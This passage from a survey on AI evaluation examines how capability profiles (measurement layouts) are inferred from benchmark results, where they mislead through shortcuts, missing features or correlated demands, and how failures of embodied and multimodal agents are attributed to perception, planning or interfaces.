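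Most other errors were also smaller for these 13 agents. For platforms, the error fell from 0.28 to 0.13, and for ramps from 0.38 to 0.27. But the error for vision rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which Burden and colleagues do not explain. In such a small group, a few poor estimates could cause the increase.

They also held out a fifth of the instances and predicted the results on them. The layout's predictions had a lower Brier score than the average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, the same score for four and a higher score for five. The layout's advantage was large for some agents with a single weakness, but small or absent for others. For the agent that struggled with lava, its Brier score was 0.067, compared with 0.250 for the average. For the agent that tended to go right, it was 0.218, compared with 0.235. No method can be expected to beat the average for an agent that passes every instance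 with the same probability, because nothing about the instances affects its chances.

This is good evidence that the calculation can recover a known profile when the layout includes the right features, but weaker evidence about real agents. The first team generated most of the results from simple rules, such as a 10% pass rate whenever lava was present, which closely resemble the layout's own formulas. A trained agent might handle ramps well in some arrangements and very badly in others, as Dreamer 3 seems to have done.

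### Profiles of social abilities

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to cooperation, using entries to the Melting Pot contest, in which AI agents interact with unfamiliar agents in simulated social situations. The contest organisers had labelled each of 51 scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Some demands always appeared together, so no analysis could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues removed these duplicates and all demands that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

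Their layout multiplies seven factors for each scenario, one for each demand. If the scenario contains the demand, the factor is the agent's ability to meet it. Otherwise, it is a "base chance", which is the same for all seven demands.

The highest-scoring entries did not always have the strongest social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions, while the top entries had a higher base chance, meaning that they did well in scenarios where the seven demands were absent. According to the organisers, the winner used hand-written rules for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have gained their high scores where cooperation brought little advantage, which the contest was not meant to reward.

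Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demand is present, but their formula includes it as a factor once for every absent demand. With all seven absent, a base chance of 0.83 gives an expected score of 0.83⁷, or about 0.27. Small differences in the base chance therefore produce larger differences in the expected score. One entry had a base chance of 0.85 and another 0.78, which correspond to expected scores of about 0.33 and 0.18. Averaging the scores in scenarios with none of the demands would be a simpler way to check the finding.

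*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement layouts to profile language model agents in a contest. All 25 teams had to use the same language model, so differences in their results came from the code they wrote around it. The five settings included haggling over fruit, organising strikes and arranging to meet at pubs. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they expected it to require. According to the profiles, the best agents differed from a baseline agent mainly in persuasion, and the worst were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

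The finding about persuasion is uncertain because every setting except haggling is labeled as requiring persuasion. A high persuasion score could also mean that an agent did better in those four settings for some other reason. The final evaluation also had only 14 scenarios, which is very few for separating this many abilities.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to general-purpose language models in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*.

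### What does a profile offer that a better predictor may not?

In both contests, other methods predicted scores at least as well as measurement layouts. Smith and colleagues found that layouts did about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. All three beat a constant prediction overall, but for some agents none of them did. In the Melting Pot analysis, XGBoost and a neural network called tabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layouts. One of these methods is probably a better choice for someone who only wants to predict scores on more tasks of the same kind.

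A profile is more useful for finding out what to fix. XGBoost might predict that an agent will fail a certain instance without giving a reason, whereas a ramp capability of 0.14 points to ramps as the problem. Linear regression gives each demand a coefficient, but Tešić and colleagues argue that these are not capabilities. A capability is a property of the agent, so it should stay the same when the evaluator changes the mix of tasks, while a regression coefficient may change. A flexible predictor can also learn that an agent succeeds at low and high levels of a demand but fails in between. The layout rules this pattern out, which helps if it is a quirk of the data but hides the agent's actual behavior if it is real.

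A layout may also predict better outside the range of the test. If all the rewards in a battery are within 5 units, XGBoost will predict the same result at 8 units as at 5, because its decision trees have no data for splitting distances beyond 5. A layout predicts that success will keep falling as distance increases. Burden and colleagues also expect a layout's predictions to hold up much better than the average score if the easy instances disappear.

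None of these studies tested that advantage. Burden and colleagues drew their held-out instances from the same batteries as the rest. Tešić and colleagues held out groups of episodes, so the same scenarios could appear in both the held-out data and the rest. Tešić and colleagues also interpreted profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than 25% of the variation in held-out scores, and Smith and colleagues required at least 35%. Such thresholds are sensible because a profile that predicts nothing is unlikely to be right.

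But a profile can predict well and still be wrong. One synthetic agent could find hidden rewards only in the cup tasks. Its inferred profile wrongly included trouble with platforms, which the cup tests didn't contain. The profile's predictions were still almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.012 compared with 0.250 for the average. The held-out instances came from the same battery, so they were unlikely to reveal the mistake. Grid or chick tests without platforms could have revealed it.

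## When can a battery not tell two explanations apart?

The blind test with 30 synthetic agents is useful for studying wrong profiles because its designers recorded why each agent fails. The inference team made mistakes when the layout lacked the true explanation or a relevant feature of the tasks, and when one capability depended on another. A later study of language models had a different problem, because hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once.

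### A shortcut that passed for noise

Agents 15 and 16 have no object permanence. They go to where they last saw the reward, a shortcut that fails only on some of the chick tests. Agent 15 passes exactly when this shortcut works, while agent 16 passes 95% of the time when it works and 25% of the time when it doesn't. Overall, agent 15 passed 99% of the 2,188 instances and agent 16 passed 94%. The inference team concluded that both had object permanence.

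Yet agent 15's results contained overwhelming evidence for the shortcut. The two explanations predict different results on the 36 chick tests and the same results on the other 2,152 instances, so only the chick tests can separate them. Suppose a fully capable agent passes a chick test with probability 0.95 and an agent with the shortcut passes with probability 0.05. Each failure is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely under the shortcut. If an agent fails all 36, the likelihood ratio is 19³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶, and its natural logarithm is 36 × 2.944 = 106.

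Agent 15's pass rate rounds to 99%, so it must have failed between 11 and 32 instances, fewer than 36. But even 11 failures would make the shortcut about 100 trillion times as likely as full capability. An evaluator who initially thought the shortcut a million times less likely than full capability would still end up almost certain of it.

The layout that Burden and colleagues used did not include the shortcut, so the failures needed another explanation. A lack of object permanence fits the results very badly. The battery had 586 tests with a hidden reward. At the same pass rates as before, 36 failures would favour a lack of object permanence by 106 on the logarithmic scale, while 550 passes would count against it by 1,619. The chick tests are also easy under this layout. They have only two sides, so the reward could be in only one other place, and the demand on object permanence is at most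 4, compared with 44 for twelve holes. No level of object permanence would lead an agent to pass the hard instances and fail the easy ones.

A small rate of random error fits much better. An agent that errs at random on 1.6% of instances would also fail about 36 of them. The layout did not record task types, so it could not directly show that the failures were all of one type.

Agent 15's profile was almost the same as that of an agent that passes everything, with object permanence at the top of the scale and noise that rounds to zero. The team attributed a slight left bias to agent 16, which it doesn't have. The uncertainty didn't indicate a problem either, because the standard deviation for object permanence was only about 1.5 on a scale of about 50. The layout predicted agent 15's held-out results less well than the average score did (Brier scores of 0.026 and 0.007, respectively), but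 the same was true of the agent that passes everything.

Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else. To outweigh the 550 passes in the example above, each chick failure would have to count about 15 times. An evaluator using the layout would then conclude that the agent lacks object permanence. That would be right for agents 15 and 16, but wrong for an agent that has object permanence and can't work out where the reward went in the dark. An evaluator who knows which tasks deserve extra weight probably also knows which shortcut they expose. Adding that shortcut to the model as a separate explanation would make the weights unnecessary.

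### Features missing from the layout

Agent 23 passes only the basic and cup tasks. Its profile attributed its failures to platforms and still predicted its results almost perfectly. Its overall pass rate of 51% matches passing all 521 basic and 598 cup instances and failing everything else. It therefore also failed the grid and chick controls, where the reward stays in view. Hidden rewards did not cause those failures, so there was some reason for the layout to attribute them to an obstacle.

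The team also described agent 23 as having low object permanence, but marked this verdict "maybe". Its estimated level was 33, with a standard deviation of 11. The standard deviation would be about 14 if every level on the scale were equally likely, so the results had narrowed the estimate only slightly. The hardest cup test requires a level of only 8 (four seconds times two other places), and an agent at 15 would pass it about as reliably as an agent at 50. Burden and colleagues say that, under the layout, failures outside the cup tasks were wrongly counted as evidence against object permanence. The large uncertainty suggests a simpler explanation, that the cup tests were too easy to determine the agent's level.

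The layout also left out wall colour. Agent 8 usually fails when the wall hiding the reward is bright green, but the team concluded that it had slight trouble with lava. Burden and colleagues suspect the lava finding was a chance result. They say the team either did not realise that colour varied or overlooked it as a possible cause.

Task type and colour would be easy to record, but if the layout gave every task type its own capability, the profile would be little more than a list of pass rates and would give no information about a new type of task. *Position* (2025) instead recommends repeating the analysis under other plausible theories of what the capabilities are and reporting where the conclusions differ. For agent 23, one version of the layout could include platforms and another task type. Both would fit, so the evaluator would know that the platform problem was only one possible explanation.

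### Memory mistaken for object permanence

Agent 17 has object permanence but a poor memory, so it struggles when the reward stays hidden longer. The layout estimated the agent's memory at 2.7 seconds, compared with 4.8 for the agent that passes everything. It also estimated Agent 17's object permanence at 28 instead of 50, and the team concluded that the agent was slightly weak in both.

Because the time hidden raises both demands, an agent with a poor memory and an agent with poor object permanence can both fail when the reward stays hidden for a long time in one of many places. Two other kinds of instance would help to tell them apart:

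| Instance | Demand on memory | Demand on object permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden for 1 second, 11 other places | 1 | 11 |
| Hidden for 4 seconds, 1 other place | 4 | 4 |

An agent with a memory of 2.7 seconds and excellent object permanence should usually pass the first and fail the second. An agent whose only weakness is an object permanence level of 7 should do the reverse.

Even these instances cannot show how good agent 17's object permanence is. The battery never has more than 11 other places, so a demand above 30 requires hiding the reward for more than 2.7 seconds, and by then agent 17 is likely to have forgotten it. A cautious estimate would therefore not rule out any value from about 30 upwards. The layout instead gave 28, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Burden and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the layout making object permanence depend on memory, but they do not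 explain why the estimate was so precise.

One recommended approach is to estimate each capability from simpler tasks before moving on to tasks that combine several. Testers could start with memory, using tasks where the agent has to remember something other than a hidden object, such as a colour or a signal. This takes more tasks, and it helps only if memory for a colour or a signal works the same way as memory for a place.

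Agent 18's designers gave it object permanence but made it confuse hiding places when there are many of them. In the layout, object permanence includes keeping track of many places, so the agent's estimated level was lower. Burden and colleagues call this a plausible inference. More tasks would not resolve the difference, because the two teams agreed about what the agent does and disagreed about what to call it.

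### Demands that rise and fall together

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it predict different results. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* gives an example of a test that looks well designed but leaves some quantities unidentifiable. Of its ten questions, one requires only skill 1, one requires only skill 2, and eight require both. In a simulation of 100,000 students who guess correctly 20% of the time when they lack a required skill, one set of estimates put the guess rates for the two single-skill questions at 0.20 each, which is nearly correct. Another set put them at 0.32 and 0.05 and fitted the answers exactly as well.

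The same thing happened with 200 students, so more data would not help. The two skills always appear together in the other eight questions, and the answers to the first two give only four equations for five unknowns. The matrix must be complete, with three questions per skill, and no two skills may have the same pattern across the remaining questions.

In real batteries, the demands on two capabilities seldom match this exactly, but they can come close. Prunty and colleagues set out to profile language models for workplace tasks, using 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each item demanded of 18 capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. For two capabilities, their ratings differed too much to be usable. Many of the remaining 16 had similar patterns of demand, because items that require a lot of one capability tend to require a lot of others too.

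Prunty and colleagues therefore grouped capabilities whose demands were strongly correlated, which left eight. For example, planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning became a single capability, while object permanence stayed separate. As a result, a system that plans badly and a system with poor spatial reasoning can get the same low score, and a user couldn't tell from the profile which problem to expect.

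### The soft-minimum rule

Some overlap remained even among the eight. Every item requires some language ability, and 97% of items require it at level 1 or 2. To estimate such capabilities, the layout needs a rule for combining several margins (capability minus demand) into one probability of success. Prunty and colleagues use a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the weakest capability:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin))

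P(correct) = σ(intercept + combined margin)

The average covers only the capabilities an item requires. The number τ controls how much the weakest one matters. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes an ordinary average, in which strengths make up for weaknesses. As τ grows, the result approaches the lowest margin. The table shows an example item with margins of 3 and −1 and an intercept of 0.

| Rule | Combined margin | Probability of success |
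|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Lowest margin | −1 | 0.27 |

Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 synthetic systems with known capabilities. They simulated each system's answers, estimated its profile from them, and correlated the estimated values with the true ones across systems. With a plain average, the correlation was only 0.61 for information integration and control, which every item requires. With a soft minimum (τ = 1), it rose to 0.83. This makes sense because under a soft minimum an item's result depends mostly on whichever capability falls furthest short, and that capability varies from item to item.

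The correlation for instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how objects and actions bring about results) fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The mean correlation across all eight capabilities was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the plain average. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because the worst-recovered capability did best at that value. This makes the rule convenient, but it isn't evidence that language models' abilities combine this way.

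### Why the shape of a profile is easier to find than its level

The intercept caused a separate problem. Raising every capability by 1 raises every combined margin by 1, and lowering the intercept by 1 cancels this. A system with capabilities of 5, 4 and 2 and an intercept of 0 therefore has the same chance of success on every item as one with capabilities of 6, 5 and 3 and an intercept of −1. The answers can show that the first capability is 3 points higher than the last, but not whether the system is strong with a low intercept or weak with a high one.

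The simulations confirmed this. When each system had its own intercept, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shape of the profile (how far each capability lies from the system's own average) but 0.12 for the level (the average itself). When all the systems shared one intercept, the correlation stayed at 0.92 for shape and rose to 0.98 for level.

The shared intercept gives all the systems the same zero point. Adding or removing a system can therefore shift all the levels, so levels from separate analyses aren't comparable. Item response theory has the same drawback.

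### Is object permanence really the weakest capability?

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, all older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Object permanence had the lowest average estimate (0.29), followed by instrumental reasoning (1.22), and semantic memory, or memory for facts, had the highest (5.59). Object permanence was the lowest capability in four systems. GPT-4o-mini was lowest in planning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was lowest in instrumental reasoning.

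The object permanence estimate was also the one most strongly correlated with other capabilities. Its strongest correlation with another capability averaged 0.73 across the systems. This correlation is between the possible values of the two capabilities for a single system, so if the level of object permanence in the layout changes, the other capability usually has to change too for the layout to keep fitting the answers. Which of the two a failure is attributed to therefore depends heavily on the layout's assumptions.

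If those assumptions are right, the entanglement is not enough to overturn the ranking. The standard deviations already reflect it, and for object permanence they average only 0.15. In the four systems where object permanence ranked lowest, the gap to the next capability was more than 1.

The assumptions are the weaker part of the case. The simulation that tested the method used the same soft-minimum rule as the analysis, so it could show that the calculation works when the rule is correct, but not that the rule is correct. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this. None of their synthetic systems used a shortcut, either. The blind test in the Animal-AI environment was harder in this respect because it included agents that the layout could not represent.

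The simulation also covered only synthetic systems with object permanence levels between 1.08 and 4.60, while the estimates for five of the six real systems were below 1.08. It therefore provides little evidence about how accurate such low estimates are.

The scales for different capabilities are also not equivalent. Level 4 means a high demand on that particular capability, and Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 for object permanence is as hard as level 4 for semantic memory. A stricter or more lenient rating guide for object permanence could change where that capability ranks in a profile. Comparing the same capability across systems avoids this problem, but the results are puzzling. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest items correctly (45%) yet had the highest object permanence estimate (1.58), while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most correctly (73%) and scored 0.27.

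It is safer to say that the six systems did worse on items rated as requiring object permanence, answering 46% correctly, compared with 56% to 65% for items requiring each of the other capabilities. Most of the items are written questions, and without matched controls, the object permanence items could be harder for some other reason.

### Finding tasks on which the explanations disagree

*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that, within a benchmark's conditions, a system that exploits the benchmark's regularities can be indistinguishable from one with the target capability. Only new tasks can then separate them. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) illustrates how to choose such tasks, using three models of how people judge sequences of heads and tails. For some sequences, the models make the same prediction for different reasons, so people's answers can't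 show which model is right. Four heads in a row separates one model well from the other two, but three heads followed by a tail better separates those two.

*Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) sets out the general method, which is to calculate how far the models' predictions diverge for each possible version of an experiment and run the version with the largest divergence. A few well-chosen tasks can separate explanations that thousands more cup tests could not. With the pass rates from the earlier example, three failures on suitable chick tests would make the last-seen shortcut 19³, or 6,859, times as likely as full capability.

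However, a new task usually brings new auxiliary demands, as the blackout in the chick tests does.

An evaluator can also choose tasks one at a time, using each result to pick the most informative next task. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) tested this on two simple models, one producing mostly positive numbers and the other mostly negative. Methods that chose their experiments identified the right model almost perfectly after one trial, while randomly chosen experiments were uninformative. For agents like Juohmaru, whose failures depend on task difficulty, Burden and colleagues similarly suggest focusing on instances near the limit of what the agent can do.

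Choosing tasks this way takes more computation, because the evaluator has to simulate the competing explanations before each choice. It also gives different agents different tasks, so their pass rates can't be compared. Finally, it favours tasks that separate the explanations already listed, and those tasks may not reveal a new one.

A battery cannot tell two explanations apart from passes and failures alone if both predict the same results on every test. For example, the last-seen shortcut and an inability to work out where the reward went in the dark may lead to exactly the same failures on the chick tests. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, however many tests an agent takes. The agent's route may still tell them apart, but an evaluator has to record the agent's position throughout each episode and decide beforehand which routes each explanation predicts. Otherwise it is too easy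 to find a story that fits whatever the agent did. The synthetic agents consist only of passes and failures, so they cannot show how well this would work.

### Adding the shortcut to the model

If an evaluator already suspects a shortcut, they can fit one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. The model with the shortcut will usually fit at least as well because it is more flexible. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) explains how Bayesian model comparison corrects for this. This method judges each model by the average probability of the results across all possible values of the model's unknown quantities, rather than by its best fit. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gives less to any one of them.

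That average can take a lot of computation, especially for models that can only be simulated. The comparison is also limited to the models included in it. Even if agent 15's results favour the last-seen shortcut over full capability by 100 trillion to one, some third explanation could account for them just as well as the shortcut does.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination, calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Duhem had raised it a century earlier with the example of light. Light might be a stream of particles or a vibration, but an experiment that rules out one does not prove the other, because light could be something else.

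Stanford argues that this happens regularly and is not just a logical possibility. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics in its day also supported the theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Since scientists have repeatedly been in this position, they are probably in it now.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies that the mere possibility of a rival explanation is no reason to give up a well-supported theory, and that critics should first produce an actual rival. Another objection is that science as a whole may think of an alternative that one scientist misses. Ruhmkorff examines two replies to this objection in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011) and finds neither convincing.

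Agents 15 and 16 fit the objection well. The battery's designers already knew about the last-seen shortcut, but the inference team's layout did not contain it. Infant research supports Stanford's side more strongly. Fifteen years passed between the drawbridge experiment and the study that tested whether infants had simply preferred the familiar swing. In the helper experiment, the bouncing climber went unnoticed for five years.

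An evaluator can sometimes detect that an explanation is missing without knowing what it is. One way is to compare a fixed model, which sets the pass rate on the 36 chick tests at 0.95, with a flexible model, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under the flexible model, each possible number of passes, from 0 to 36, has a probability of 1/37, or 0.027. If an agent passes 34 tests, the result has a probability of 0.28 under the fixed model, which is then about ten times as well supported as the flexible one. If the agent passes only 25, the most that agent 15's overall pass rate allows, the probability under the fixed model is less than one in a million. The flexible model is then about 33,000 times as well supported, even though it includes no assumption about shortcuts.

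This check gives the evaluator a reason to look more closely at the chick tests. But it works only because someone had grouped the instances by type. If a shortcut caused failures that were scattered across the groups, they could still be mistaken for noise.

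## What causes failures in visual and embodied tests of current AI models?

Language models have also taken the Animal-AI tasks. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let three models that accept images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) control the agent. Each model made three attempts at the 40 tasks that children and competition agents had taken in the 2022 comparison. The models passed some tasks on the first two levels but very few on later levels, and the children did better on every level.

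These models are long out of date, but the study shows how many things can go wrong when a language model has to act. The model wrote short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps. The simulator carried out each script and then sent back one image. Mecattaf and colleagues list several ways in which this arrangement could have caused failures:

- The model saw nothing while a script was running. If it turned right round, it could miss a reward that it had passed halfway through the turn.
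- Steering was coarse, and the models often lined up almost correctly with a reward and then narrowly missed it.
- Each episode allowed at most 30 scripts, while the children and competition agents had only a time limit. The cap mattered most when a task had many rewards or needed many small adjustments.
- The children could learn from one task to the next, but the models started each task afresh.

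The instructions made the steering problem worse by forbidding turns of less than 25 degrees. The simulator rounds turns down to a multiple of six, so the smallest permitted turn was 24 degrees. Suppose a reward is ten units away and 12 degrees to the right. After the smallest right turn, it is 12 degrees to the left. If the agent then goes straight ahead, it passes about two units from the reward's centre (10 × sin 12° ≈ 2.1). The agent is one unit across, so it misses any reward less than about three units wide. It could turn 30 degrees right and then 24 degrees left to correct its aim by six degrees, but that would use two of its 30 scripts.

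Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that language models may lack some of the physical common sense that children have. To show this, they would need controls in which the models used the same scripts but the reward stayed in view. The first level, whose tasks require little more than finding food and going to it, already serves as a rough control. The models failed some of these tasks, so something other than a poor understanding of hidden objects or tools caused those failures.

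It would also help to give adults the same scripts, single images and cap. If they did badly too, the interface would be at fault. Another useful check would be to show a model the images and ask where the reward is. A model that answers correctly but never reaches the reward probably has trouble with steering.

The researchers also gave the models a worked example of an episode, with images, before the tasks on the first three levels. With the example, GPT-4o did better on the second and third levels, and its result on the third reached the lower end of the children's range. The other two models did not improve consistently. GPT-4o's improvement could be luck, because there were only 12 attempts per level, but it may also mean some of its earlier failures came from unfamiliarity with the arena.

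### Newer models with better controls

Newer models do much better in a different simulator, Habitat, which uses scans of real buildings. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra follow 100 written routes through buildings it had not seen. The model stopped within three metres of the destination on 86% of them.

However, the software around GPT-6 Astra removed many of the difficulties that earlier models had faced. It provided views in four directions, the agent's exact position and a map of everything seen so far. The model could pick a spot on the floor in an image, and the software would plan a path and steer there. After a collision, or at a checkpoint the model had chosen, the model could look again and revise its choice. The 86% reflects both a better model and a much easier way to move. Running GPT-6 Astra with the old scripts, or GPT-4o with the new software,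 would show how much the model and the software each contributed.

Results from another benchmark, GOAT-Bench, suggest that the software matters a great deal. Each episode is a series of searches in one building. With the NavHarness system, GPT-6 Astra completed every search in 36.9% of episodes. With Sheng and colleagues' system, the same model did so in 94%, although it could also question a guide that knew where the targets were. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might blame the model for failures it could avoid with more help.

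Precise movement still seems to be a weakness of current models. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which GPT-6 Astra chose target positions for a simulated robot's hand. The model did best on tasks that depended on understanding objects and instructions, and worst on tasks that needed precise or fast motion. A low score on a task that needs such motion would therefore be poor evidence that the model misunderstands objects.

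### Correcting one component at a time

When an agent consists of separate components, an evaluator can compare each component's output with a reference. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CanTest for three agents that follow written instructions in Habitat. The last column of the table gives the share of failures that became successes when the researchers replaced the faulty component's output with the reference.

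| Component | Reference for its output | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (which objects are in view, and where) | Labels and positions from a separate image-labelling model | 84–86% |
| Memory (what the agent has seen so far) | That model's labels for the earlier views | 81–84% |
| Planning (the route) | A near-optimal route from a program with the full map | 86–90% |
| Decision (the next move) | The next move in the agent's own plan | 95–97% |

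A mismatch does not show that a component caused the failure. An agent might mistake a sofa for an armchair and still walk to the right room, or it might make the mistake in an episode that it was going to fail anyway. To test whether an error caused a failure, CanTest replaces each error in the failed episode, one at a time, with the reference output and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent now succeeds, CanTest counts the error as a cause. If several errors qualify, it attributes the failure to the earliest.

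This is much stronger evidence than a mismatch alone, because it shows that the agent would have succeeded without the error. But the conclusion also depends on which other errors the agent makes. Each made-up episode below contains a perception error followed by another error.

| What happens | Correct only the perception error | Correct only the later error | CanTest blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses a door and therefore plans a bad route | success | success | perception |
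| The agent misses a door, but would have planned a bad route anyway | failure | success | planning |
| The agent misses a door, and would also have stopped too early on any route | failure | failure | nothing |

In the third episode, either error alone is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one makes no difference. The evaluator would have to correct both together to see that they account for the failure. This case resembles that of the agent that fails both a test and its control.

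The references are also less fair to some components than to others. The planning reference comes from a program that has complete information about the building, so substituting its route can make an agent succeed even if the agent's planner did as well as possible given what the agent had seen. The memory reference uses the labelling model's view of the past instead of the agent's own. If perception mistakes a lamp for a vase and memory accurately stores "vase", the test counts an error against memory as well as perception. Choosing the earliest error often fixes this, but only if correcting perception at that point is enough to make the episode succeed.

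Chen and colleagues present the high repair rates as evidence that the references are accurate. The rates do show that the references are useful to the agents. But CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error has already turned the failure into a success, so the repair rate should be 100%. Random variation between runs might account for the shortfall, but the paper does not explain it.

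The results also don't show which component fails most often. CanTest generates new instructions to find failures, and it found 23% to 34% more than the best competing method. As it finds more failures from one component, it puts less weight on that component in the search. For one agent, it found an average of 72 perception failures and 53 planning failures, but the proportions could be quite different in ordinary use.

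### How each failure ended

A simpler approach is to sort failures by how the episode ended. *MarvisNav* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object such as a chair. At each junction, a model that takes images and text, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash, chooses where to explore next. A separate object detector determines whether the target is in view.

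Across three benchmarks, 58% to 65% of failures ended with a false detection, in which the agent mistook something else for the target. Another 23% to 34% ended when the agent ran out of steps, and 7% to 12% when the robot got stuck. At first sight, the remedy is a better detector, and most of these failures would be no reason to doubt the other model's reasoning.

The last event in an episode is not always what caused the failure. An agent that ended on a false detection may have spent hundreds of steps in the wrong rooms, which gave it many more chances to make one. The model that chooses the route can also contribute directly, because the detector accepts weaker evidence whenever that model's output indicates that the target may be visible. An agent that ran out of steps may have walked past the target without recognising it, which would be a perception failure. To estimate how many failures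 were due to detection, Wang and colleagues could rerun the failed episodes with a perfect detector and count how many succeed.

Some failures came from defects in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues inspected all 1,000 episodes of one benchmark, HM3D v0.2, and found defects in 52. Some scans had holes or missing surfaces that made the target unreachable. In other episodes, the label did not match the object, or the part of the building that the agent could reach contained no valid target. The agent passed 81.2% of the 1,000 episodes and failed 188. If it failed all 52 defective episodes, they make up 28% of its failures, and its success rate on the sound episodes was 86%.

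That is probably an upper limit, because some of the defective episodes may be passable. Sheng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with its guide on 100 randomly chosen episodes of the same benchmark, and it passed them all. If 52 in 1,000 episodes are defective, the chance that a random hundred contains none is less than 1 in 200. But the guide had access to the location the benchmark counted as correct and could have led the agent there even when the label was wrong, so the perfect score does not show that the benchmark is sound.

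### Supplying what the model may have missed

Another way to locate a problem is to give the model correct information and see whether it still fails. Sheng and colleagues did something similar by giving the agent a guide that answered its questions in ordinary language. The guide was a second copy of GPT-6 Astra that could see the agent's position, the target and the shortest route. On the 100 written routes, the success rate rose from 86% without the guide to 100% with it.

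The agent could therefore carry out the necessary movements on the 14 routes it had failed, or at least on any that it did not fail by bad luck. It had lacked information that the guide could give it. That information could have been what an object was, which room the instructions meant or where a corridor led, so the result doesn't separate perception from planning. A guide that only named the objects in view would test perception better. If the agent still failed with that guide but succeeded with directions, the problem would probably be in interpreting the instructions or choosing the route.

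Puzzles make it easier to help a model with perception alone. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An evaluator can present the grids as images or as rows of numbers that stand for colours. A model that solves a puzzle from the numbers but not from the images can evidently find the rule, so it probably fails on the images because it misperceives the grid.

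Presenting the grids as numbers adds a difficulty, however, because two squares that touch vertically in the picture may be far apart in a line of text. A model that fails with the numbers might still have been able to find the rule. If the evaluator uses written descriptions instead, whoever writes them has to see each grid separately, because someone who has already compared the grids might mention exactly the features that matter and so do part of the reasoning for the model.

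### Reversing the correct answer

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 230 models on abilities that people develop in childhood, using 1,503 questions about images and videos. GPT-4o answered 97% of the tool-use questions correctly, compared with 92% for people, but only 53% of the object-permanence questions, compared with 88% for people. To find out whether models relied on shortcuts, the researchers altered the images for 45 of the questions so that the same question had the opposite answer, a method they call "concept hacking".

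For example, a photograph might show a bridge stretching into the distance. The far end looks narrower, but the correct answer is that the bridge is equally wide all along. In an altered picture, the bridge really does get narrower. A model that has only learned to answer "equally wide" for pictures of this kind would pass the original and fail the altered version. A model that judges only by appearance would do the reverse. Li and colleagues interpret the four possible results as follows.

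| Original question | Altered question | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | has the core knowledge |
| correct | wrong | uses a shortcut |
| wrong | correct | lacks the core knowledge |
| wrong | wrong | lacks the core knowledge |

The last two rows are too harsh, because a model that has the knowledge can still get the original question wrong by misreading the picture or misunderstanding the question. Suppose a model understands perspective perfectly but has an independent 20% chance of misreading each picture, and answers wrongly whenever it does. It would get both questions right on 64% of pairs, seem to use a shortcut on 16%, and seem to lack the knowledge on 20%.

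Average scores on the original and altered questions are more informative than the result for each pair. The model with poor visual perception would score 80% on both. A model that relies on a shortcut would do well on the originals but score below chance on the altered questions, where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Poor perception alone could lower a model's score to chance, but usually not below it.

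Li and colleagues found that a substantial group of models, including GPT-4o, scored well on the originals and below chance on the altered versions. Another group showed the opposite pattern. Poor visual perception cannot easily explain either pattern. Most models scored above chance on both versions but lower than people, and their failures may have a mixture of causes. With only 45 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between scores on the two versions are weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

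When the researchers also put a short explanation of the relevant concept before each question, average accuracy rose by more than six percentage points. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from not recognising what the question was about, rather than lacking knowledge. However, the explanation may also have supplied some of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

### Answering by drawing

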